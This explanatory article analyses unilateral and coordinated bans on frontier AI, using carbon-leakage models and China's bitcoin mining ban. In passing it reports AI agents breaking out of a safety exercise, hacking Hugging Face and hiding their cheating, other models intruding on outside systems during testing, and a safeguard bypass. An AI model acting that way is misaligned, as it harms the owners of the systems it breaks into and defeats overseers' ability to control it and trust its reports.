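# Unilateral and coordinated bans on AI development: effects on risk, investment and innovation elsewhere

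## What a ban on AI development would restrict, and who has proposed one

A ban on AI development is a law that forbids a defined category of work on artificial intelligence, with or without an end date. Most proposals concern frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) or superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost all intellectual work). No country appears to have banned frontier development, but two members of the United States Congress have introduced a bill that would do so. The most common objection to such a law is that if one country stops alone, the dangerous work will continue under its rivals' control.

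### Who makes frontier models, and how

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. To make one, a company runs tens of thousands of specialised chips in data centres for weeks or months. The training process adjusts the numbers, at first by having the network predict text and later by rewarding it for completing tasks. Researchers choose the data and the method, and test ideas on smaller models first. The total computation used is called the model's training compute and is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic. A chip of Nvidia's H100 class performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak. Ten thousand such chips, working at 40 per cent of that peak, perform 10^25 operations in about 29 days.

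Only a few companies can raise enough money for the chips, buildings, electricity and salaries that frontier AI development requires, so a law aimed at a handful of firms could cover most of the frontier. The best known are the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their nearest competitors are Chinese and include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. President Trump claimed in September 2026 that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Advocates of a pause also assume that the United States has a lead, meaning the time by which one country's best models are ahead of a rival's. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imagined dialogue, the supporter of a pause argues that China is losing the race and therefore has the stronger incentive to stop.

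Trump wants to defend the US lead in AI, and told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" it. His administration has set up a voluntary process for developers to share frontier models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

### What a restriction can prohibit

The most direct restriction forbids superintelligence but leaves present products alone. It is hard to apply because developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it. Common Dreams reported in November 2026 that Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had criticised a plan to regulate models case by case, saying that scientists and regulators have no reliable way to determine a model's potential future dangers. A ban based on what a system can do faces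 the same difficulty.

A compute threshold avoids this problem, since a company can calculate how many operations a training run will use before it begins, and an inspector can compare the figure with the chips in the building. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* summarises a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI dangerous, and reports some agreement that a successful pause would need a threshold of this kind. Governments would ban models trained with more compute than, for example, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and would enforce the ban by monitoring high-performance chips. A fixed threshold becomes less effective over time, because training methods improve every year, so the same number of operations yields a more capable model, and cheaper chips put that number within reach of more people. Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in the debate, also expected companies to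 build models that escaped the definition on a technicality.

Legislators can instead restrict the construction of data centres. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Senate, would stop new construction until Congress passes safeguards. Such a measure would affect every use of AI, because running a trained model also takes computing power, but developers could still train models on chips already in place.

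A ban could also target recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop more capable AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could be used to develop its successors. Such a rule would restrict how companies develop AI. The work happens on a company's own servers and much of it looks like ordinary programming, so an outsider would probably need access inside the company to detect a breach.

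Bans on particular uses restrict developers the least, and some are already law. The European Union's AI Act prohibits practices such as social scoring, but it allows developers to train models with more than 10^25 operations, subject to extra duties. Amodei expects that the most feasible agreement between rival governments would be a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He considers a substantial limit on the overall rate of development the least feasible, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*.

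How long a ban lasts matters as much as what it restricts. A pause is a temporary stop, either required by law or chosen by a developer. Pacing limits how fast capabilities advance without stopping them, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has said explicitly that he wants only pacing. Short pauses can create a compute overhang, in which computing power accumulates unused while training is on hold and developers can then make a sudden jump when the pause ends. Partly for this reason, the organisers of the 2023 debate found nobody to defend the six-month pause that thousands of people had called for in an open letter that March. Some participants preferred a "surgical" pause, which would begin when the leading developer was on the verge of building dangerous AI and would be slightly shorter than its lead over its competitors. David Manheim, another participant, wanted a pause that would last until a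 government agency was ready to review frontier models.

### Whom a restriction binds

A unilateral restriction binds one country or one company while its rivals remain free to continue. A coordinated ban binds several countries, each on condition that the others comply. Proposals exist at most points on the range between the two.

A single company can restrict itself, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. The bill now before Congress would bind everyone in the United States. The scheme in *Pause For Thought* would bind participating governments, which would refuse to export advanced chips to countries outside the agreement. The campaign group PauseAI asks for the widest of these restrictions, a treaty for an international pause with China among the signatories.

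Some AI company leaders would support a pause only if others also paused. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support one if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, and Amodei spoke in similar terms about slowing down a month later, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. A conditional pause goes further, because one party stops first and resumes only if rivals do not join within a stated time. David Krueger, who gave the keynote speech at a round of pause protests, uses the term more loosely for a sequence in which company leaders agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China, then the rest of the world. The hard part of all such offers is knowing whether others have paused, which requires verification, the means by which parties check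 that the others keep an agreement.

### The proposals for a legal ban

The best-known call for a prohibition is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. The institute is a non-profit that had also organised the 2023 letter. Signatories of the Statement include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind present AI. In a single sentence, the Statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. The 2023 letter had called for a six-month pause, but the Statement sets no end date. It also names no government, sets no threshold and does not mention enforcement, so people with very different ideas of how a ban should work could sign it.

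Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill counts a system as superintelligence if it either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

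Sanders and Casar appear to have narrowed their bill's definition of the systems it covers in the three weeks between announcing and introducing it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their earlier summary, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. That would have included a model only as good as a person. Their release for the bill as introduced, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only systems that exceed human performance across most domains. Somebody would still have to decide which domains count and whose performance sets the standard.

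The bill's ban on superintelligence would be permanent. The bill would also pause "advanced" AI, which Stan reports as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would affect developers first, because outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, somewhat above that threshold, so practically any successor to today's leading models would be covered. A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, sets its threshold for advanced systems ten times higher, at 10^26, according to a summary on Congress Docket. In the example above, that means a hundred thousand chips for a month instead of ten thousand. The pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Because it has no fixed end date, an administration that disliked the law could presumably prolong the pause or cut it short by how it ran the department.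 Afterwards, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

Casar has also drawn attention to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Read literally, the clause on deception might cover existing models. In July 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents broke out of a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that they tried to hide their cheating. Which models the clause covered would depend largely on how the department interpreted it.

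The bill would prohibit any person or entity from developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing a forbidden system. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty that the sponsors compare with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says this penalty would apply to certain company decision-makers, and to individuals outside companies, who recklessly broke the law. Companies could forfeit intellectual property and other assets, and could also face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution. The bill would also penalize attempts to circumvent the ban. This might cover an American company that moved its training abroad, but probably not a foreign company with no business in the United States.

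To prevent superintelligence from being developed abroad, the bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against it, coordinate with allies and use tools such as export controls. The new department would have to pursue those agreements with the State Department. The sponsors say the ban and the pause do not depend on these efforts succeeding. The measure is legally unilateral, though its sponsors hope other countries will coordinate with it.

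The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and it has not left committee. Its supporters in the industry include a safety researcher at OpenAI and a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking only for himself. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for a more measured approach.

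### The disagreement over acting alone

The first argument against a national ban is that the country would lose its lead. Suppose China is two years behind the United States, a figure *Pause For Thought* uses for illustration. If American developers stopped and Chinese developers continued at the same speed, the gap would halve after one year and close after two. After that, China would have the most advanced systems without having taken part in the ban. Amodei wants development to slow down but calls a stop "infeasible and undesirable", and his first reason is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

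Belrose's version of the argument is about safety more than power. She expects the least safety-conscious researchers to join laboratories in countries without a pause, working remotely if they prefer not to move, while those countries' governments encourage investment in the hope of getting ahead. She also expects illegal laboratories inside the banning country to rent computing power abroad. If she is right, a ban could reduce AI development worldwide and still increase the danger, because less careful people would be doing the work that remained.

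Those who would stop regardless fear a different danger. Sanders and Casar describe superintelligence as a machine that humans cannot control, whereas Trump's claim that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" assumes that the winner controls what it has built. If Sanders and Casar are right, building it first protects nobody, and the country closest to doing so is the most urgent one to stop. The incidents Sanders's office cites, in which AI systems got out of test environments or broke into outside computers, all involved American companies.

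A ban might also slow the rivals. A country that is behind can advance by fast-following, which means using what the leader has shown, published or released. One form is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Without new American models to learn from, Chinese developers would have to do more of the research themselves. If that halved their speed, they would need four years instead of two to reach the point where the Americans had stopped.

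Hardly any campaigner defends a unilateral halt as a complete policy. *Every Debate On Pausing AI* makes this complaint at length, quoting PauseAI, Krueger and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most famous advocate of a pause, all of whom ask for an international halt. The Sanders–Casar bill only partly fits that description, because it would require American developers to stop whether or not China had agreed to anything. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. He also said that no other industry works by voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a fair reply to companies that would rather regulate themselves, but it does not answer the objection about China, which depends on how much of the forbidden work would reappear abroad and how dangerous it would be there.

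## How displaced activity changes the risk that a national ban removes

When one country puts a price on carbon, some of the emissions it avoids reappear in countries without a price. Climate economists measure this with the leakage rate, which is the increase abroad divided by the reduction at home. If a ban on AI development stops an amount H of restricted activity at home and the leakage rate is L, activity abroad rises by L × H. Activity could mean training compute, spending or research effort, provided the unit is the same at home and abroad. A unit abroad may be more or less dangerous than a unit at home, so the risk weight w gives the danger of a displaced unit relative to a home unit.

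The ban removes H units of risk at home and adds w × L × H abroad. The net change in risk is therefore

−H + wLH = −H(1 − wL).

If L is positive, the ban raises total risk only when w is greater than 1/L.

Suppose that H is 100 and L is 0.3, so 30 units reappear abroad. If those units are as dangerous as the ones that stopped, total risk falls by 70. If they are twice as dangerous, it falls by 40, and if they are about 3.3 times as dangerous, it does not fall at all. The table adds two other leakage rates. All the numbers are illustrative, because there has been no national ban from which to measure L.

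| Leakage rate (H = 100) | Change in activity abroad | Net change in risk, w = 1 | Net change in risk, w = 2 | Net change in risk, w = 5 | Break-even w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0.3 | +30 | −70 | −40 | +50 | 3.3 |
| L = 1 | +100 | 0 | +100 | +400 | 1 |
| L = −0.2 | −20 | −120 | −140 | −200 | none |

When L is 1, the ban only moves the work abroad, so it makes the world more dangerous if the weight is above 1. When L is negative, activity abroad falls too, for example because foreign developers depended on research from the banning country. The ban then reduces risk more if foreign laboratories are careless, because they do less work.

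People who disagree about national bans often disagree about w without naming it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on companies that rent out computing power, expects unilateral rules to push malicious actors and high-risk projects into places with less scrutiny. That would put w above 1. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the "wild west" of Chinese AI development as largely a myth, which would bring w closer to 1 for work that moves to China. If the foreign developers are well behind, w could be below 1, because a less capable model can do less damage.

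It also matters whether L and w rise together. *AI regulation*, an academic study of how companies choose between legal regimes, describes companies sharing their gains with local governments, which encourages those governments to keep regulation light. If that happens, the places that attract the most work will be the ones that supervise it least, and calculating with averages will overstate how much risk a ban removes. Suppose there is an even chance of L = 0.1 with w = 1 and of L = 0.5 with w = 3. Using the averages, 0.3 and 2, a ban on 100 units would appear to remove 40 units of risk. The expected reduction is actually 20, because the higher values of L and w occur together.

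### How activity moves abroad, or falls there

Companies might relocate in response to a national ban. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to jurisdictions with minimal oversight. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) predicts that even a tax on data centres would have this effect, as firms that can move would train and run their models elsewhere.

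The largest American companies probably could not move abroad against their government's wishes. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* points out that the president can block exports of chips and freeze assets without asking Congress. Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, and a frontier company would need to move millions. It would also lose its American banks and investors, and its leaders could go to prison for taking the models with them. Staff would be harder to stop. In the discussion of the paper, its author agreed that they could probably move abroad and join foreign companies, though without their employer's intellectual property. The argument depends on American power over the chip supply, so it does not apply to most other countries.

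Customers can switch to foreign suppliers even if no company moves. Something like this began in June 2026, when the U.S. Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its new models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. Within a day, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI had announced its model GLM-5.2 and was telling international customers that they could not rely on American models, according to AI Central's newsletter article *Investor and Informant*. Zhipu's shares closed 33 per cent higher the following Monday. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, also described the suspension as an opening for Chinese rivals. However, the share price reflects investors' expectations,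 and the order restricted access to finished models without stopping anyone from developing new ones. Payments from customers who switched would add to foreign development only later, by financing more training.

A ban also frees inputs that developers elsewhere can use. In the climate case, a carbon price reduces demand for coal and oil, which lowers the world price and leads other countries to burn more. If American developers stopped buying AI chips, the manufacturers would presumably look for other buyers and might have to lower their prices. The United States has an unusual ability to prevent this, because it and its allies control the manufacture of advanced chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that the United States could refuse exports to countries without adequate oversight, but warns that this approach carries significant risks. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders,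 the data-centre moratorium bill would ban exports of AI computing infrastructure to countries that lack safeguards for safety, workers and the environment. Export controls on chips would not stop the money and researchers freed by a ban from going to developers abroad.

But a domestic ban would also stop much of the flow of knowledge to foreign competitors, leaving developers who advance by fast-following with less to copy. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, by Leahy and Alfour, lists ways American companies help their competitors: they publish techniques, release software, sell access to models that Chinese developers then distil, and train employees who later leave. The two write for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The order against Anthropic may also have reduced this flow. AI Central claims that several leading Chinese laboratories had relied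 heavily on Claude's outputs for training and that the order cut them off from the best ones. If the newsletter is right, the order gave Chinese companies customers but also took away some of their training material.

The weight w probably differs between the channels through which activity moves. A team that moved from California to Canada might keep its safety methods, while a foreign company that gained customers would keep using its own. The formula can account for this by summing w × L across the channels. If L is 0.1 for relocation (w = 1), 0.3 for new customers (w = 2) and −0.2 for lost knowledge (w = 2), the sum is 0.3, and a ban on 100 units removes 70 units of risk.

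### What climate economists have found

Carbon leakage is the closest well-studied parallel. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate wherever it is emitted, so w is always 1 and economists need to estimate only L.

Estimates of carbon leakage, the share of a domestic emissions cut offset by increases elsewhere, vary widely. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, reviewed research on schemes in which governments cap emissions and companies trade permits. In 25 modelling studies, leakage ranged from −8.25 to 90 per cent, with a mean of 27.27 per cent. An earlier meta-analysis by Branger and Quirion found a typical range of 5 to 25 per cent and a mean of 14 per cent. Leakage can be much higher for small, open economies. *Carbon leakage in a small open economy* (2020) estimates about 70 per cent for a Danish carbon tax, so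 the world's emissions would fall by only 30 per cent of the Danish reduction. The paper attributes the high figure to the European Union's climate policies.

Leakage rates can also fall outside the usual range. One American study that Chen and colleagues reviewed estimated leakage at 42 per cent, but the total might exceed 100 per cent if extra coal exports and gas production abroad are counted. *Economic and environmental effects of unilateral climate actions* (2014) found that leakage could even change from positive to negative under different assumptions about how easily one input can replace another.

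In the models that Chen and colleagues compared, leakage falls as more countries take part. Covering another ten percentage points of world emissions lowers the estimated leakage rate by about 4.7 points. In one study, leakage through trade and competition fell from 28 to 3 per cent once China joined the European Union's effort. Border tariffs and subsidies designed to prevent leakage reduced it by about nine points but did not eliminate it.

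Studies of existing schemes find less leakage than models predict, at least in trade. Chen and colleagues pooled the better studies and found no statistically significant effect on international trade or on emissions that companies shift between their own sites. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues studied multinationals that already operated in several regions, where leakage should be easiest to find. Among 1,122 companies, 261 of them subject to the European scheme, they found no sign that emissions had moved out of Europe between 2007 and 2014. In Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama, companies reduced emissions even at sites that the local schemes did not cover.

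Investment is the exception, as the pooled studies show a clear shift towards unregulated places, including from Chinese pilot schemes where the carbon price averaged only about $5 a tonne.

Models and measurements give different results partly because they cover different effects. A model can estimate a policy's effect on a whole economy while holding everything else constant, but the result depends heavily on its assumptions. A study of real companies usually covers only one channel and has to separate the policy's effect from those of recessions and changing energy prices. Governments also softened the schemes that economists later measured. The European Union, for example, gave vulnerable industries generous free permits, which reduced their incentive to leave. Models often leave out relocated investment because they assume that capital cannot move.

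This evidence is only a weak guide to AI. A carbon price makes production somewhat more expensive, whereas a ban makes it illegal, and Dechezleprêtre and colleagues' reassuring conclusion covers only modest price differences. The findings on investment seem more relevant, because frontier developers repeatedly decide where to build. If an AI ban leaked at the mean rate in the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, displaced work would have to be about 3.7 times as dangerous as work at home to cancel the ban's benefit, compared with 1.4 times at Denmark's rate.

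### Which harms a country can remove alone

Some harms stay where developers build or use a system. Gulf News' *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on US companies building data centres overseas* notes that data centres have raised electricity prices, pollute the air and consume vast amounts of water. Atlantic Council's *To avoid an AI data-center bubble, Washington must change how it works* reports that the average household's utility bill could rise by $14 to $37 a month by 2040. A country that forbids a data centre spares its residents these harms even if the company builds the same one abroad. For that country w is zero, although people living near the new data centre bear the harms instead. Harmful uses can also be local. The European Union can protect its residents from social scoring whatever other governments allow.

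Other harms cross borders. Criminals can use a model from one country to attack computers in another, and models have broken into outside systems without anyone asking them to. Besides the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, MeriTalk lists three organisations that Anthropic's models entered during testing and a company that one of Meta's models hacked. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that failures and misuse can spread internationally from countries with weak regulation, so even well-governed states remain exposed.

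For deliberate misuse, the leakage rate can be high even when hardly any development moves, because an attacker who loses access to an American model needs only a foreign one that is good enough. AI Central points out that no government order can withdraw a model once its developer has released its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) under a permissive licence. In the June suspension, for example, the U.S. government was worried about a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic noted that rival systems could already reproduce the vulnerability, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*. A national ban still helps against misuse while the home country's models are clearly the best, since it leaves attackers with weaker tools, but that benefit shrinks as foreign models catch up.

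Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against people's wishes and nobody can stop it, could harm everyone. If the system is capable enough, a person in Ohio faces much the same danger whether it first ran in Texas or in Hangzhou. A national ban removes only the part of this risk that comes from AI development in that country.

Leahy and Alfour distinguish superintelligence from what they call its precursors, the tools and resources needed to build it. They believe a country gains by banning superintelligence at home even if no other country does, because an uncontrollable system capable of staging a coup threatens that country's government too. Precursors, which include computing power and present AI systems, are also useful to armies, scientists and businesses. Leahy and Alfour therefore call a domestic ban on new data centres "unilateral disarmament", and say it would not stop superintelligence.

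Leahy and Alfour make a good case against the data-centre ban as a way to reduce the risk of losing control of AI. Developers could keep training on existing chips and spend the money they saved on data centres on better algorithms. Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, cost around $43,000 to train and that an equivalent now costs about $73. Climate economists call this problem internal leakage, in which a rule that covers only part of an industry pushes production into the part it leaves out. Better algorithms may also be easier to move abroad than a data centre.

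Leahy and Alfour add that American companies could build their data centres in other countries. That seems more realistic than a whole company leaving, because several already plan to build abroad. TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'* mentions a $15 billion Google investment in Finland and plans by Meta and Anthropic in Canada. Trump has threatened a "tremendous tax" on such projects, though he admitted he had not first discussed it with his officials. An American company that trained its models in Finland would still be subject to American law, so a ban on developing certain systems could apply to it even though a ban on building data centres could not.

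Leahy and Alfour's point about disarmament also has some merit for harms that cross borders. They describe Anthropic's Claude Mythos as superhuman at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. A country that stopped expanding its computing power might find it harder to run such models to defend itself while attackers abroad kept improving theirs. But they leave out the local harms, which a data-centre ban does prevent and which are a large part of why people support one.

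The case for banning superintelligence alone rests on the same premise as the Sanders–Casar bill, that nobody could control such a system. If somebody could, a country that gave it up might be handing a decisive weapon to a rival. Miotti (2026), who founded ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. A rival that agreed would have little reason to take over the forbidden work, so L would be low. At least one important company does not seem to agree, since Leahy and Alfour themselves name Alibaba as openly pursuing superintelligence.

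It is also difficult in practice to ban superintelligence without restricting its precursors, because a law meant to take effect before anyone builds superintelligence has to cover some weaker systems too. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would cover many systems that Leahy and Alfour would count as precursors. A country acting alone would therefore bear some of the costs they warn about, even if its only aim was to ban superintelligence. For precursors, they prefer international agreements whose provisions take effect only once enough countries have joined.

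### Foreign work that would continue anyway

A common objection to a national ban is that it would not stop work already under way abroad. In 2023, after the open letter calling for a six-month pause, Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* argued that an American moratorium "would have no force internationally". It predicted that governments and companies elsewhere would keep investing in large AI systems and that the United States would fall behind.

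Taken literally, the claim that foreign developers will carry on anyway does not show that a ban fails to reduce risk. If they merely continue as before, L is zero and the ban removes all H units. The formula leaves out this continuing work, F, because the ban does not change it. Assuming for simplicity that all foreign work has the same weight, w, the ban reduces total risk from H + wF to wF. Anyone who thinks wF alone is intolerable will find the ban inadequate, but it still reduces the total. To show that the ban achieves nothing, an opponent would have to argue that foreign developers would do more than they otherwise would, which is a claim about L.

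Brookings makes a better argument when it says that the United States should stay at the forefront and use what it learns to identify and mitigate risks. If American safety research makes foreign AI safer, a ban that ends the research raises w for every foreign unit, including those that would have existed anyway. The net change becomes

−H(1 − wL) + F × Δw,

where Δw is the increase in the weight of existing foreign work, and w in the first term is the weight after the ban. Suppose that H is 100, L is 0.3, F is 60, and the ban raises w from 1 to 1.5. The first term is −55 and the second is +30, so the ban removes only 25 units of risk instead of the 70 it would have removed had the weight stayed at 1. How large Δw would be is hard to say. It would be small if researchers could go on studying existing models during the ban, which most proposals seem to allow, and larger if the important problems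 appear only in models that nobody at home may build.

### When risk does not add up by units

The formula treats 100 units of activity as 100 times as risky as one. That is reasonable for electricity bills, and perhaps for the number of scams, but it may be quite wrong for loss of control, where the danger could depend on whether anyone passes a certain level of capability. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) discusses the hypothesis that AI progress will be discontinuous, as distinct from extremely rapid but continuous. It also cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world.

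If AI becomes dangerous only above a capability threshold, where displaced work goes matters more than how much there is. Thirty units of work spread over thirty small laboratories might never produce a dangerous system, while the same amount added to the strongest foreign laboratory could be enough to produce one. A ban with a low leakage rate could therefore do much more harm than one with a high rate.

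A ban also changes when the danger arrives. Suppose that American developers would reach the dangerous level in three years and their nearest foreign rivals in five. If the Americans stop and the rivals continue at the same speed, the danger arrives two years later. The delay is only one year if American researchers and customers help the rivals get there in four, but it is four years if the loss of American research slows them to seven. The ban would bring the danger forward only if the rivals got there in less than three years, which would require them to work more than two-thirds faster. The delay is worth most if people use it to make the system safe or to persuade the rivals to stop as well.

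## Where computing goes when one place restricts it

Computing power is the easiest to track of the things a ban could push abroad, because somebody has to buy the machines, house them and supply them with electricity. China banned bitcoin mining, a kind of industrial computing, in 2021, and Singapore paused approvals of new data centres from 2019 to 2022. The results give some idea of how fast machines move and where they go, though neither government was trying to slow AI.

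### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin is a digital currency without a central operator. Miners around the world use computers to compete to guess a number, and the winner adds the next block of transactions to a shared record and receives new bitcoins and fees. A miner's chance of winning depends on its share of the network's computing power, which miners measure in exahashes (10^18 guesses) per second, or EH/s. De Vries, Gallersdörfer and colleagues (2022) report in *Revisiting Bitcoin's carbon footprint* that in May 2021 about 2.9 million specialised machines were making 160 EH/s and drawing about 13 gigawatts of electricity.

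In March 2021, Inner Mongolia became the first Chinese province to ban cryptocurrency mining on environmental grounds. Sichuan and Xinjiang followed in May and June, and by the end of June no miner in China was openly operating. The Bitcoin network's computing power fell by 38 per cent that month. Rauchs (2021) notes in *Geographic shift* that this was roughly China's share beforehand, so Chinese miners seem to have switched off almost together.

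The table combines his figures with those in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

| Share of the network's computing power | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| China | 46% | 0% (reported) | 21.1% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% |

China's share was already falling before the ban. It was 75.5 per cent in September 2019, when the American share was 4.1 per cent, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. Some of the American growth after the ban would therefore have happened anyway.

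That makes the leakage rate hard to calculate, even with unusually good data. China had about 70 EH/s in May 2021 and the rest of the world about 90. By August the rest of the world had about 121, so it had gained 31 while China had apparently lost 70, which gives a leakage rate of 0.44. By January 2022 the rest of the world had about 148 and China was back to about 40, which gives a rate of 1.9. The August rate is probably too low, because many machines had not yet been set up elsewhere, and the January rate is certainly too high, because it counts all foreign growth as an effect of the ban. The worldwide total is a safer measure, and it had almost recovered by December. The ban cut worldwide mining for about six months, and may have left it somewhat lower afterwards than it would have been without the ban.

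China's return to second place looks like a failure of enforcement. Reported Chinese computing power rose from zero in August to 30 EH/s in September, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance concludes that a large underground industry had formed, using small, scattered sites and off-grid electricity. But it doubts that miners could have built so many hidden sites in a month. Many had probably never stopped, and had used virtual private networks, which make a computer appear to be in another country, until they felt safe enough to stop hiding their location. If so, the table exaggerates both the collapse and the return.

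The estimates also rest on a sample of mining pools, which miners join to share their rewards. The pools that supplied the data had only about a third of the network's computing power, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. De Vries and colleagues checked the estimates against two events. China's estimated share of the network was 44 per cent just before the crackdown, and the network then shrank by 45 per cent. Kazakhstan's estimated share was 18 per cent, and an internet shutdown there in January 2022 cut the network's computing power by 15 per cent. The sample seems good enough for broad conclusions.

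The miners who moved also used dirtier electricity. De Vries and colleagues estimate that renewable sources supplied 41.6 per cent of the network's electricity in 2020 and 25.1 per cent in August 2021, largely because miners lost access to hydropower in Sichuan and Yunnan. Carbon emissions per kilowatt-hour may have risen by 17 per cent. Coal's share fell from 39 to 30 per cent, but much of the coal-fired mining was now in Kazakhstan. De Vries told Fortune (2022) that Kazakh coal power emits 50 per cent more carbon than Chinese coal power, partly because the plants are old.

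These figures allow a rough estimate of the risk weight, w, for carbon. The estimate assumes that half the network moved, that Chinese mining had been about as clean as the average, and that nothing else changed. For the average to rise by 17 per cent, the half that moved must have become about 34 per cent dirtier, so w was about 1.3. The ban would then have increased the world's emissions if the leakage rate was above 0.75. The paper says only that carbon intensity "may have" increased, because its estimate combines uncertain locations with electricity data from 2019.

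### How far AI training resembles mining

Cryptocurrency mining recovered quickly partly because the machines were easy to move. Before the ban, Chinese miners already took theirs to Sichuan and Yunnan for the wet season, when hydropower was plentiful, and back to the coal regions afterwards. Each machine works independently and needs little more than electricity and an internet connection. AI chips are also easy to ship, but they are of little use for frontier training until tens of thousands of them are connected in a building with enough power and cooling. Preparing that building could take a year or more, compared with perhaps weeks to move the chips.

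The more important reason is that bitcoin pays out a fixed reward. The software adjusts the difficulty of the guessing so that somebody wins the reward about every ten minutes, however many machines are competing. When 38 per cent of the computing power disappeared, each remaining machine could expect to win about 60 per cent more bitcoin (1/0.62 is about 1.6). The extra bitcoin paid for new machines in Texas and Kazakhstan.

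In symbols, let R be the total daily reward and c the daily cost of running one unit of computing power. Miners keep adding units until the reward per unit, R/N, has fallen to c, so the network settles at

N = R/c.

This equation does not depend on whether mining happens in China, so a national ban changes N in the long run only if it raises c, for example by forcing miners to use more expensive electricity.

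AI developers do not share a fixed reward as miners do. If American companies stopped training new models, some of their customers would go to foreign rivals, as Zhipu hoped they would during the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Other customers would keep using existing American models, and some spending would not happen. Foreign developers would also need researchers who know how to train a frontier model, whereas a new miner needs hardly any expertise.

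Mining machines are also useless for anything else, so Chinese owners had to ship them abroad, sell them or hide them. AI chips can run existing models as well as train new ones. Under a ban on training alone, American companies could keep using most of their chips at home, especially if demand for AI services kept growing. Bitcoin mining is therefore close to a worst case for a national ban, and AI training would probably move abroad less and more slowly.

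A frontier training run would also be harder to hide than cryptocurrency mining. Thousands of miners in sheds and warehouses can contribute to the same network without knowing of one another, but a training run split up that way would be much slower because its chips constantly exchange results.

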